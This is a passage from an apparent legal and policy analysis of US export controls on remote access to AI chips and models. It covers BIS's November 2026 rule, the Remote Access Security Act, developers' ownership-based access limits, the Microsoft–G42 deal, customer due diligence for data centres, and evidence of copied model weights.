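The critics reply that BIS is regulating a service. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to expand the agency's authority because it restricts how companies outside the United States provide computing power to their customers, a service that BIS's 2009 opinion had placed outside the EAR. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the bill to regulate remote access.

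BIS's argument seems strongest for new shipments, where an item crosses a border and the exporter knows how the data centre will use it. Most end-use controls work this way. The argument is weaker when an operator in Johor rents chips it already owns to a new customer, because the chips don't move and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. Still, the EAR already counted a change in an item's use as an in-country transfer before the new rule.

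The 90-day deadline is the most legally doubtful part, because a data centre that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips doesn't obviously export, reexport or transfer anything. That may be why BIS threatened such operators with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly can control, instead of ordering them to stop.

The agency's support for the bill is awkward, but it doesn't prove that the agency lacks the power now, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. A company challenging the rule in court would still surely quote the agency's support, along with what the bill's sponsors said in the House.

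### The Remote Access Security Act

The House debated the bill on 12 January 2026 and passed it that month by 369 votes to 22. In Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, says that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, says only that the law doesn't "explicitly" cover remote access. Lawler's statement contradicts BIS's present position, but Amo's is consistent with it.

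The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but wouldn't need their approval.

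The House text is broader than the November rule. It has no threshold, though BIS could set one by regulation. It isn't limited to foreign data centres, so BIS could use it to restrict rentals in Virginia. It also isn't limited to D:5 companies. Michael Baumgartner of Washington told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text printed in the Record refers to any "foreign person".

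The bill could also affect hosted models, which the debate hardly touched on. It covers "items", which under the Export Control Reform Act include software and technology as well as chips. A foreign customer who uses a closed model through an API might be remotely accessing the software on the developer's server. In that case, BIS would have a much better legal basis for an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, if the Secretary found a serious risk. The bank's letters in Malay would be an unlikely target, but the definition could cover the bank because it is a foreign person.

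The text applies to access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", although it keeps the higher standard of intent for criminal cases. A cloud company might therefore face civil penalties for carelessly giving a prohibited customer access, even if it didn't know who the customer was.

As of 18 November 2026, the bill had not become law, according to WilmerHale. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Data centres with existing D:5 customers would still have to meet the February deadline, under a rule whose legal basis the bill might have settled.

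## What a no-remote-access commitment says

A supplier that sells H100s to a data centre in Johor can't know who will log in to them, but BIS may still hold it responsible, so it has good reason to ask the buyer for a no-remote-access commitment. Developers ask their customers for similar commitments about models, partly to protect their own business.

A complete commitment would state who promises what to whom, which people or companies it excludes, what they may not access, and which acts count as access. Those acts include logging in to a machine, administering it, and viewing, copying or downloading a file. The commitment would also state how long it lasts and whether the customer must impose it on its own customers, which lawyers call a flow-down clause. It would give someone the right to check compliance, require someone to report a breach, and set the consequences of one.

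Real commitments leave much of this out. Two that BIS drafted are public, as are the terms Anthropic posts online. Nvidia's latest requirement for data centres is publicly known only through press reports, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have described their 2024 agreement but not published it. No public contract appears to expressly ban remote access to a closed model's weights.

### Who promises, and to whom

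Section 740.27 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which BIS never enforced, contained a template certificate for buyers of advanced chips in partner countries. A Japanese data centre company, for example, would have signed it once and given it to the exporter. The exporter would have kept it on file and would have had to send it to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached a total of 253,000,000 TPP, or almost 16,000 H100s.

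In January 2026, BIS allowed case-by-case review of some chip sales to China and required the exporter to make the promises. To sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company on these terms, Nvidia must certify to BIS how that company will treat its own customers. Nvidia doesn't run the company's servers, so it has to get most of the information from the company.

Nvidia seems to have been uncomfortable with this. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relays a February Reuters report that the US government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia hadn't accepted the customer-check requirement as drafted. Reuters relied on one unnamed source.

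By November, Nvidia itself was reportedly making cloud companies promise to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on five people familiar with the matter. The requirement applies to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed it on by word of mouth.

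Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* quotes the company as saying US policy encourages clouds "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a cap on Chinese customers. Press accounts differ on when the requirement starts. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the start in the summer and describes the requirement as worldwide, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* puts the start in November.

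If a cloud company later signs a contract that doesn't mention the unwritten 51 per cent requirement, it can argue that it never agreed to the requirement, especially if the contract has a clause stating that it is the whole agreement between the parties. Many contracts have such a clause, including Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

The customer makes its promises to Anthropic by accepting those terms online or by starting to use the service. The bank in Kuala Lumpur buys through a reseller, so it may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) still claims to cover customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, along with anyone else who submits inputs. Whether the bank has promised to follow the policy probably depends on the reseller's contract with the bank. The people who wrote the letters have promised nothing, because the bank submits the letters.

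### Which people it excludes

The 740.27 certificate would have excluded many customers besides Chinese companies. Its signers would have agreed not to rent out the chips, without permission from BIS, for training the largest AI models for anyone located, headquartered or with an ultimate parent outside the partner countries. The bank would have been among the excluded customers, though its fraud detection requires far less training than the certificate covered.

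The January 2026 condition bars remote access to the chips by anyone on the Entity List or under certain US sanctions, and by any military or military-intelligence user. It can't exclude Chinese companies in general, because the buyer is one. BIS also requires a list of the intended remote users that will rent the chips and are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. Being named in that list doesn't exclude a company, but BIS can take it into account before approving the sale.

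In the reports on Nvidia's requirement, the excluded group is "Chinese" business above 49 per cent. Nobody has reported whether a company counts as Chinese because of its headquarters, its owners or its location. The bank, with its 15 per cent Chinese shareholder, would presumably count as Malaysian, but a cloud company close to the limit would want to be sure.

In March 2024, Anthropic's terms let customers on Google's cloud and their users use Claude only "in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports" (Anthropic, 2024). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore met that condition. In September 2025, Anthropic closed this gap by extending the exclusion to companies whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), these include companies that are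 more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions.

The word "include" means a smaller stake might still count if it comes with control, such as the power to appoint most of the board. "Indirectly" can be ambiguous. If a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm, the group has a majority at each step but an effective share of only 36 per cent in the software firm.

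Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new versions of its policies, which took effect on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the changes on foreign ownership as a clarification covering majority control by "persons" from unsupported regions, so an individual owner may now count as well as a company. Another Russian report, 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), refers instead to "citizens" of unsupported states. Under that wording, a firm in Singapore owned by a Chinese emigrant might lose access, while under Kommersant's it could depend on where the owner lives. The firm would need to check the policy itself to settle this.

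Employees are in a different position from owners. Staff of a company registered in Russia may not use Claude for the company's work, even from abroad, but a Russian citizen who works for an independent company in a supported country isn't excluded because of their passport, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026). In practice, this distinction may not be applied consistently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes users who lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport and others who kept theirs. The US order of June 2026, by contrast, excluded people by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need nationality-based controls.

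OpenAI seems to restrict access mainly by location. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's products were unavailable within China. It also quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI, calling Anthropic's ownership rule the first formal, public one by a major US AI company. Anthropic has since described itself as the only leading developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. If so, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could buy model access from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

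An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes that the rule also covers organisations that reach Claude through cloud services. Yet Chinese companies, including ByteDance, have reportedly continued to use Claude through foreign subsidiaries and clouds. The Free Press Journal reports that this use broke Anthropic's terms but apparently not the law.

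### What excluded companies may not reach

Most of these promises concern chips or hosted models, and their wording often doesn't restrict a related activity. The 740.27 certificate covered renting out chips to train models above the 10^26 threshold. Someone outside the partner countries could still have rented the same chips to run a finished model or train a smaller one. Companies that received only weights under the same exception wouldn't have had to sign the certificate.

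Nvidia's requirement limits the amount of business, which the reports describe in terms of both services and revenue. These measures can give different results. For example, a Chinese customer that pays more per chip than other customers could account for 45 per cent of a cloud company's chips and 55 per cent of its revenue.

It also matters whether the cloud company calculates the share for each data centre or for its whole business. A company with 1,000 H100s in Johor and 1,100 in Jakarta could rent all the Johor chips to one Chinese company and stay within Nvidia's limit, because they are about 48 per cent of its total. But it could still break the law. The Chinese company would be the only remote user in Johor, so BIS would say that the chips there were "for" it under the older section 744.23. The new rule would also require a licence, because 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold.

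The promise may no longer matter in Southeast Asia. On 26 November, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The suspension would affect a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers as much as one with 49 per cent.

The January 2026 condition is unusual because it covers chips, weights and use of a model separately. No barred party may get remote access to the chips. If the Chinese buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must also verify two promises about models trained on them. The first is that the weights won't go to an end user that the licence application didn't disclose, "or without authorization from BIS". The second is that no barred party will get remote access, directly or indirectly, to "any algorithm trained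 on" the chips.

In ordinary English, an algorithm trained on chips is a model, so a Chinese cloud company that trains a chatbot on H200s probably has to stop a military laboratory from asking it questions. But BIS doesn't define "algorithm". It is also unclear whether a company may transfer weights to any recipient named in its application or whether BIS must also approve each transfer.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and this condition seems to allow little of that. A cloud company that posts weights online transfers them to anyone who downloads them, including people the licence application couldn't have named. Read literally, the condition requires the company to ask BIS before posting them. It may be hard to persuade a Chinese company to accept that, and harder to find out which chips the company used for a given model.

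This commitment is the closest thing to a ban on remote access to weights in a public text, but it protects Americans from what a Chinese company might do with its own model rather than protecting an American developer's weights from theft. It also forbids transferring the weights but not viewing them, so a barred engineer who logs in to a server and reads the file may not have received a transfer until she copies it.

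Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services", to train competing models on them, or to resell them without Anthropic's approval, but they don't mention weights. OpenAI's 2023 business terms came slightly closer by prohibiting attempts to extract a model. Such clauses are aimed at customers who send prompts through an API. To restrict engineers who can log in to the storage server, developers probably rely on employment contracts, cloud contracts and internal security rules, which they seldom publish.

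The January condition applies to barred parties being "granted" remote access, so its scope depends partly on what counts as granting. A cloud company that gives an Entity List company an account has clearly granted it access. If the Entity List company instead uses a stolen password, nobody has granted it access, although the cloud company's weak security may have made the theft possible.

### How long it lasts and who checks

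The written texts become thinner once they turn from the ban itself to its upkeep.

| | 740.27 certificate | January 2026 condition | Nvidia's requirement, as reported | Anthropic's Commercial Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | No end date | New contracts only; no end date reported | Until either side ends the contract; some sections survive |
| Passing the promise on | The signer promises only for itself | The exporter must verify compliance by the buyer or its cloud customers | Not reported | Users must follow the same terms; resale needs approval |
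| Checks | None in the certificate | BIS confirms relevant facts by methods of its choice | Not reported | The customer must answer reasonable requests about its identity and use |
| Reporting a breach | None in the certificate | None in the condition | Not reported | The customer must report a compromised account |

The January condition has the strongest checks. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must also test samples of the chips before they leave the United States. But the test only checks whether the chips are as fast as the exporter claims, so it doesn't show who will use them. For remote access, BIS relies on the buyer's description of its customer checks and on whatever BIS can find out itself.

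It is hard to set the duration of a promise about weights, because a file can outlast both the contract and the chips. Anthropic's Commercial Terms list the sections that survive termination, which include the one containing the export clause but not the bans on duplicating the service and training a competing model. A catch-all also preserves any provision that has to survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", and Anthropic would surely argue that this covers a customer who saves the model's answers and starts training a rival the day after the contract ends. A developer that delivers actual weights shouldn't rely on a catch-all to keep its restrictions in force.

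Leaving out a duty to report breaches may do the most damage. If the operator in Johor discovers that a customer has a Chinese parent company, it might prefer to end the rental without telling its supplier, who would never learn of the breach.

### Microsoft and G42

The best-known commitment with government backing concerns the United Arab Emirates. American officials and members of Congress were worried about the business ties between G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and Chinese firms. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board.

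Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which they wrote in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In their announcement, G42 agreed to run its AI applications and services on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft agreed to help bring AI and cloud services to more countries in the region. The companies also said they would support a $1 billion fund for software developers. Both committed to following American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

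That announcement contains little about remote access. Microsoft executives described more specific terms to Reuters the following month. They said G42 would check who was using Microsoft's chips and wouldn't let Chinese companies use them to train models. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to rely on Emirati courts. American newspapers also reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell how it defines a Chinese company or whether the ban also covers running a finished model.

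Smith also told Reuters that the partnership might later involve sending model weights to the Emirates, but gave no firm date. He said weights couldn't yet be kept encrypted while a model was running and that a solution was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre, with restricted entry, for the chips and the weights. In 2024, then, Microsoft had described possible protections for weights in the Emirates but had published no promise about who could log in to the machines that held them.

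The arrangement has since grown well beyond one contract. In May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was using its chips in the Emirates to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as well as its own. Copies of some closed models are therefore presumably in the country. If they are, Microsoft's staff and controls protect them, and G42's promise about Chinese customers is of limited use against an intruder.

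The US government also began to deal with G42 directly. That same month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy advanced chips, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The government can refuse further shipments if G42 breaks those requirements, whereas Microsoft, to which G42 owed its duties under the 2024 contract, is its shareholder and supplier and might hesitate to punish a valued partner. The November 2026 rule continues this direct approach by making an exception for preapproved companies in the Emirates. The conditions of that approval may now matter more than anything Microsoft and G42 agreed in 2024.

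### An illustrative clause

Suppose the developer finally lets the bank keep an encrypted copy of the closed model in its machine room, and both sides want a promise that covers the weights themselves. The following wording is an illustration and doesn't come from any real contract:

1. The Bank shall not allow an Excluded Person to log in to or administer a machine that holds the Model Weights, or to view, copy or download the Model Weights.
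2. Sending the Model an input and receiving its output is not access to the Model Weights.
3. "Model Weights" means the Model's trained parameters, including any that tuning has changed or added, whether encrypted or readable.
4. "Excluded Person" means a company headquartered in a Listed Country, a company more than 50 per cent owned by such companies, directly or indirectly, and anyone working for either.
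5. The Bank shall not resell use of the Model without the Developer's written consent, and shall impose this clause on anyone who buys it.
6. The Bank shall keep login records, show them to the Developer on request, and report a suspected breach within 24 hours. This clause applies until the Bank has destroyed every copy of the Model Weights.

The bank first offers the model to its business customers through an API, and an employee of a Chinese carmaker sends it a prompt about a late payment. The carmaker is an Excluded Person, but under paragraph 2 the bank has not broken the commitment. Without that paragraph, the developer could argue that it had, because the employee signs in to a service that runs on a machine holding the weights.

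Next, the bank hires a maintenance firm whose Dutch engineer gets administrator rights on the server. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of the firm, she is an Excluded Person because of the words "anyone working for either", even if she has never been to China. Even though the weights are encrypted and she can't read them, the bank breaks its promise as soon as she starts work, because paragraph 1 includes "administer". A version that barred only viewing, copying and downloading would let her maintain the server, with the hardware protecting the file. A Chinese citizen on the bank's own staff could have the same rights without a breach, because the test in paragraph 4 is a person's employer, not their citizenship.

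In the third case, the bank has tuned the model on its old letters, and one of its data scientists finds a way to download the tuned weights to a laptop. They count as Model Weights because paragraph 3 includes parameters that tuning has "changed or added". But paragraph 1 restricts only Excluded Persons, and the data scientist isn't one, so the clause allows the download. The developer needs another sentence: "Nobody shall copy the Model Weights from the approved machine." This would apply regardless of anyone's nationality or shareholders, and it would probably protect the file better than the rest of the clause.

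Finally, the bank sells its letter-writing service to three small lenders, one of which belongs to a Chinese bank. The lenders receive only drafts, so paragraph 1 doesn't apply. Paragraph 5 decides the case because the bank needed written consent to resell. If the developer had consented without asking who the buyers were, the Chinese-owned lender could use the model freely. The bank would have to impose the clause on it, including paragraph 2, under which a prompt doesn't count as access to the weights. A developer that wants to keep such companies from using the model at all must add a separate promise about use, similar to Anthropic's ownership rule.

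## Finding out who the customer is

An operator can keep excluded companies off its chips only if it can identify them among its customers. Banks have long checked who their customers are to keep criminals from opening accounts, a practice called "know your customer" (KYC). In November 2026, BIS gave chip suppliers strong reasons to demand KYC from foreign data centres. Developers that sell hosted access still mostly decide for themselves how much to check their customers.

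### From sign-up to use

Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to rent 800 H100s from an operator in Johor. The operator asks for the company's registration papers and the signatory's passport, and compares them with Singapore's company register. These checks can show that the company exists and that the signatory is authorized to act for it, but they reveal little about its business. A company registered last month has papers just as good as those of one that has traded for twenty years. Payments can reveal more, and if another company pays the bills, the operator should ask why.

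The operator also records the company's address and, once the service starts, the internet addresses from which its staff log in. The internet addresses indicate roughly where users are, but BIS's chip rules depend mainly on where a company is headquartered. A company doesn't count as Chinese under those rules just because one of its Malaysian engineers logs in from a hotel in Shanghai.

So the operator has to look into ownership, and it may have to search for both the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain). If a Chinese state-owned group owns the Singaporean company, the ultimate parent is easy to name, but there may be no individual owner. If a man living in Shanghai owns all the shares himself, he is the beneficial owner and there is no parent company. Either search can stall at a holding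 company in a country that doesn't publish shareholders' names, and then the operator has to rely on what the customer tells it.

Intended use is harder to check. The customer may write that it will fine-tune models for retailers, but the operator often can't see what the customer runs. The operator might notice that all 800 chips are working together for weeks, which suggests training but doesn't show who it is for. Katten recommends getting written statements about intended use that specifically cover model training. If a statement is false, the operator at least has a breach of contract to act on and a record that it asked.

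All of these answers can go out of date. Six months after the checks, the owner may sell 60 per cent of the company to a Chinese group, or the company may take on a Chinese client. The operator will learn of such a change only if it repeats its checks or the customer keeps a promise to report it.

The name on the contract may differ from the user's for ordinary business reasons. A subsidiary may sign for its whole group, a reseller may buy capacity for others, and a consultancy may train a model for a client. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), by Torres Trade Law, therefore distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing. The Singaporean company could truthfully answer every question about itself and still be working for a client in Shenzhen.

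### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies carry out many of these checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company would have needed a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, the locations where the customer would use the service, and the names of the customer's beneficial owners. It would also have had to record the IP address and time of each login, and keep its records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

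The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over a customer or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. American banks apply a similar test. They must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

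A percentage threshold makes the work manageable but leaves gaps. Five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below it. Even a person who owned the whole Chinese insurance group would have only 15 per cent of the bank in Kuala Lumpur. An American provider wouldn't have had to record that person unless they had substantial control by some other means.

The provider would have had to verify all this using documents, other methods or both. Its program would have had to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it still couldn't form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed programs of their own. The American provider would have had to hand over a reseller's program within ten days of a request from the department, and drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller hadn't fixed its failings.

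These duties would have let the government learn who the customers were, but they would not have excluded anyone for being Chinese. The proposal was mainly about cyberattacks. The government could have ordered providers to restrict particular foreign persons or countries if it had reasonable grounds to link them to such attacks. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have given its real name and rented the chips.

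A separate duty would have required providers and their foreign resellers to report to BIS when a foreign person trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity (Baker Botts, 2024). The draft left the exact technical conditions to later guidance. Those conditions would have mattered a great deal because the draft defined "training" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning. If the bank had rented its 64 chips from an American provider, the provider might have had to report the bank's fraud-detection version of gpt-oss-120b, depending on the conditions the department set.

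The proposal would not have covered the bank's letter-writing service. The draft applied to services that let customers run software they choose, and hosted access doesn't allow that.

In March 2025, AGORA still listed the rule as proposed, and the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalised it since. The proposal relied on two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. The November 2026 rule does little to replace the proposal, so an operator in Virginia seems to have no general federal duty to find out who owns a foreign company that rents its chips, although the operator must still comply with sanctions.

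### What a chip supplier must now ask

Under the November rule, anyone who sells chips or servers to a foreign data centre has to look at both the data centre and its customers. The seller is expected to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons who are located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or who have an ultimate parent there. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

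The screening question has no 25 per cent threshold. Read literally, it covers even a Shanghai pensioner's hundred shares in a listed Malaysian bank. The question is broader than the licence requirement, so a positive answer should lead to further questions, not automatically to a licence application. But Holland & Knight think the note on screening may widen the definition of "ultimate parent" itself to include control as well as ownership. If they are right, a customer could count as a D:5 company if a Chinese minority shareholder effectively runs it.

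Sometimes there is a third layer, the customer's own clients. The restriction covers customers that train or provide models for D:5 companies, so the operator in Johor has to ask the Singaporean company about its clients. WilmerHale notes that the supplier's checks have to extend to these more distant relationships. The supplier may be relying on an answer that has passed through two other companies.

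If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can still sell without a licence if it resolves the doubt first. For a small data centre, a calculation might be enough. One with room for only 300 H100s and no links to other sites can't provide the computing power of 758, whoever its customers are, though the supplier would still need to check the older rule on chips supplied "for" a Chinese company. For a larger data centre, the supplier would need better evidence, such as an independent audit. If it can't resolve the doubt, it has to apply for a licence or give up the sale.

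BIS had already recommended some of this in guidance from May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) describes the guidance, which suggested examining customers' ownership, visiting data centres or using independent auditors, and requiring detailed certifications from customers. The warning signs included a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, and one whose headquarters the seller couldn't determine. BIS said it might treat a lack of checks as an aggravating factor in enforcement action. The 2026 presumption makes it much riskier for suppliers to go ahead without knowing who the customer is.

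### Cost, confidentiality and privacy

Holland & Knight call the rule's overall effect "a significant new compliance burden". A server maker that sells to 40 data centres with 200 customers each would have to account for 8,000 customers and any changes in their ownership. Small operators may be hit hardest, since they need lawyers and corporate databases for perhaps a dozen tenants. Morrison Foerster advise affected companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

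Chip suppliers might also reasonably ask for relief similar to what the US government has proposed for banks. BIS said it wrote its rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Within days of the rule's release, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, proposed to reduce the burden of ownership checks for banks. According to Holland & Knight, banks would no longer have to collect ownership information each time an existing corporate customer opened another account, and they could get it from third parties if the customer certified that it was accurate.

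Confidentiality is another problem. A data centre's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and the supplier that asks for it may also sell to those competitors. The data centre may also have promised its tenants not to reveal that they are customers.

Privacy law can also apply, because records of shareholders and directors contain personal data. Under the EU's data protection law, a duty that exists only in American regulations doesn't count as a legal obligation that permits a company to disclose such data. A data centre in Frankfurt would need another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in buying chips, and a lawful way to send the data to the United States. If it concluded that it couldn't share the records, the supplier would face the same presumption as if the data centre had refused.

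The case for the duty is that the operator signs the contracts and receives the payments, while BIS can't easily inspect a building in Johor. The supplier has some power over the operator, because the operator will need more chips in a few years. Without the presumption, an operator with something to hide would do best to stay silent, and a supplier would be safest asking nothing, because it breaks the rule only if it has knowledge.

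That case is strong for a tenant with 800 chips but weak for one with eight. The objections about confidentiality and privacy seem easier to meet than the one about cost. The supplier needs to know how the data centre checks its customers and whether restricted companies get too much computing power, and it may be able to learn both without seeing every shareholder's name. An independent auditor could examine the records in Frankfurt and report how many customers have D:5 owners and how many chips each one rents. But BIS would have to accept such a report as sufficient, and it should say so before suppliers start paying for audits.

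### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

The best-known case of a Chinese company using restricted chips through an intermediary abroad involves INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal reported the arrangement in November 2025. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech to use remotely.

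INF Tech could use 32 racks of 72 chips each, or about 2,300 chips. By the National Law Review's figure for this model, the racks have about 83 million TPP in total, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule.

The arrangement appears to have been lawful under the rules as most of the industry read them in 2025. Exporting such chips to Indonesia didn't yet require a licence, and the October 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting. BIS's May 2025 guidance did warn suppliers about chips for training models on behalf of Chinese companies. But as Morrison Foerster explained it, a supplier also had to ask whether it had knowledge of a military-intelligence use or a use in weapons of mass destruction. The reported facts don't show that anyone in the chain had such knowledge.

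BIS might now disagree. On its reading of the 2023 rule, the shipment always needed a licence if INF Tech used more than half of the Jakarta data centre's computing power. That argument would be much weaker if the 32 racks were a small part of a larger site. A new sale on the same terms would clearly need a licence, because of both the destination and the customer. If the existing arrangement continues, Indosat has to get a licence for it by 17 February 2027.

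Better identity checks would probably have changed nothing, because according to the newspaper, INF Tech was the intended user and wasn't hiding behind another company's name. The 2024 proposal wouldn't have helped either, even if it had been in force. It covered cloud services owned by Americans or operating in the United States, along with foreign resellers of those services, but Indosat was selling the use of its own machines in Jakarta. Such a sale can now be blocked because of who the customer is.

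A check of Indosat's customers also wouldn't have revealed Inspur's stake in the company that sold the servers. In the November screening question, the supplier asks about the data centre's tenants, so someone else has to ask about the sellers.

### Resellers and shared accounts for hosted models

This kind of inquiry is much harder to justify for hosted access. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them cost about $1.1 million a month, which is enough to pay for a lawyer and a site visit. But a small firm can start using a hosted model within minutes and may spend only $30 a month.

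Resale makes it even harder to identify the customer. The bank in Kuala Lumpur buys its letter-writing service from a reseller, so the developer or cloud provider has the reseller's contract and payment details on file. If the reseller sends all its customers' requests through one account, the developer sees a single Malaysian company with a lot of traffic. It can't tell the bank's requests from those of a Chinese-owned manufacturer that uses the same reseller, so only the reseller could apply the developer's ownership rule to them.

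A reseller may be reluctant to turn away paying customers. Anthropic requires its approval for resale, so it can set conditions first. It could require the reseller to check who owns its customers, keep records and attach a separate code to each customer's requests. The code needn't reveal the customer's name. If some requests look suspicious, Anthropic could use their code to ask the reseller about that customer and have the reseller suspend it without cutting off others.

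Cloud companies can similarly stand between the developer and the customer. When a cloud company sells the model and promises not to share prompts with the developer, the developer relies on that company to check customers when they open accounts and monitor them afterwards. Customers may have good reasons to prefer this, but it means the developer knows less about who is using the model.

Shared accounts cause a smaller version of the same problem. If forty employees use one login, the records show which company sent a request but not which employee. A subsidiary that meets the developer's ownership rule may let a sister company use its account, perhaps without realising that the sister company doesn't meet the rule. Giving each employee a login and naming the permitted companies in the contract would prevent honest mistakes of this kind. These measures would do less to stop deliberate deception,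 which the developer may detect only from the pattern of requests.

Even a well-run check on a customer may reveal little about who uses the model when the customer builds a product on it. A travel company's chatbot might answer 50,000 people a day, and neither the developer nor the travel company will ask each of them who they work for. There is little need to if the chatbot only suggests hotels. A developer can reserve more detailed questions for customers that buy in bulk, resell general access or want its most capable models, much as BIS reserves its licence requirement for large rentals.

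## Detecting copied weights and imitated models

Suppose the developer lets the bank in Kuala Lumpur keep an encrypted copy of the closed model. Eight months later, a start-up in Shenzhen releases a model that writes much like it. Someone may have copied the weights from the bank or anywhere else that holds them. The start-up may instead have trained its own model on the original's answers or built a good model independently. A copied file would leave traces on the machines that held it, while training on answers would leave traces mostly in the developer's record of customers' requests.

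### Evidence from the machines

The developer could ask for several kinds of evidence about the copy in the bank's machine room.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who could alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The bank or its contractor | An administrator, unless each entry also goes to a separate system | A disk that someone carries away; what an authorised user later did with a file |
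| Network records | The bank and its internet carrier | Each could alter its own records, but not the other's | The content of encrypted traffic; anything that leaves on a disk |
| Attestation reports | The key service | Whoever runs the key service; someone with a leaked signing key could forge one | Events after start-up, flaws in approved software, some physical attacks |
| On-site audit | The auditor and whoever pays for the audit | The bank, if it can tidy up before an announced visit | Anything between visits or at another address |
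| Whistleblower | An employee or former employee | That person, who may lie or misremember | Everything, if nobody comes forward |

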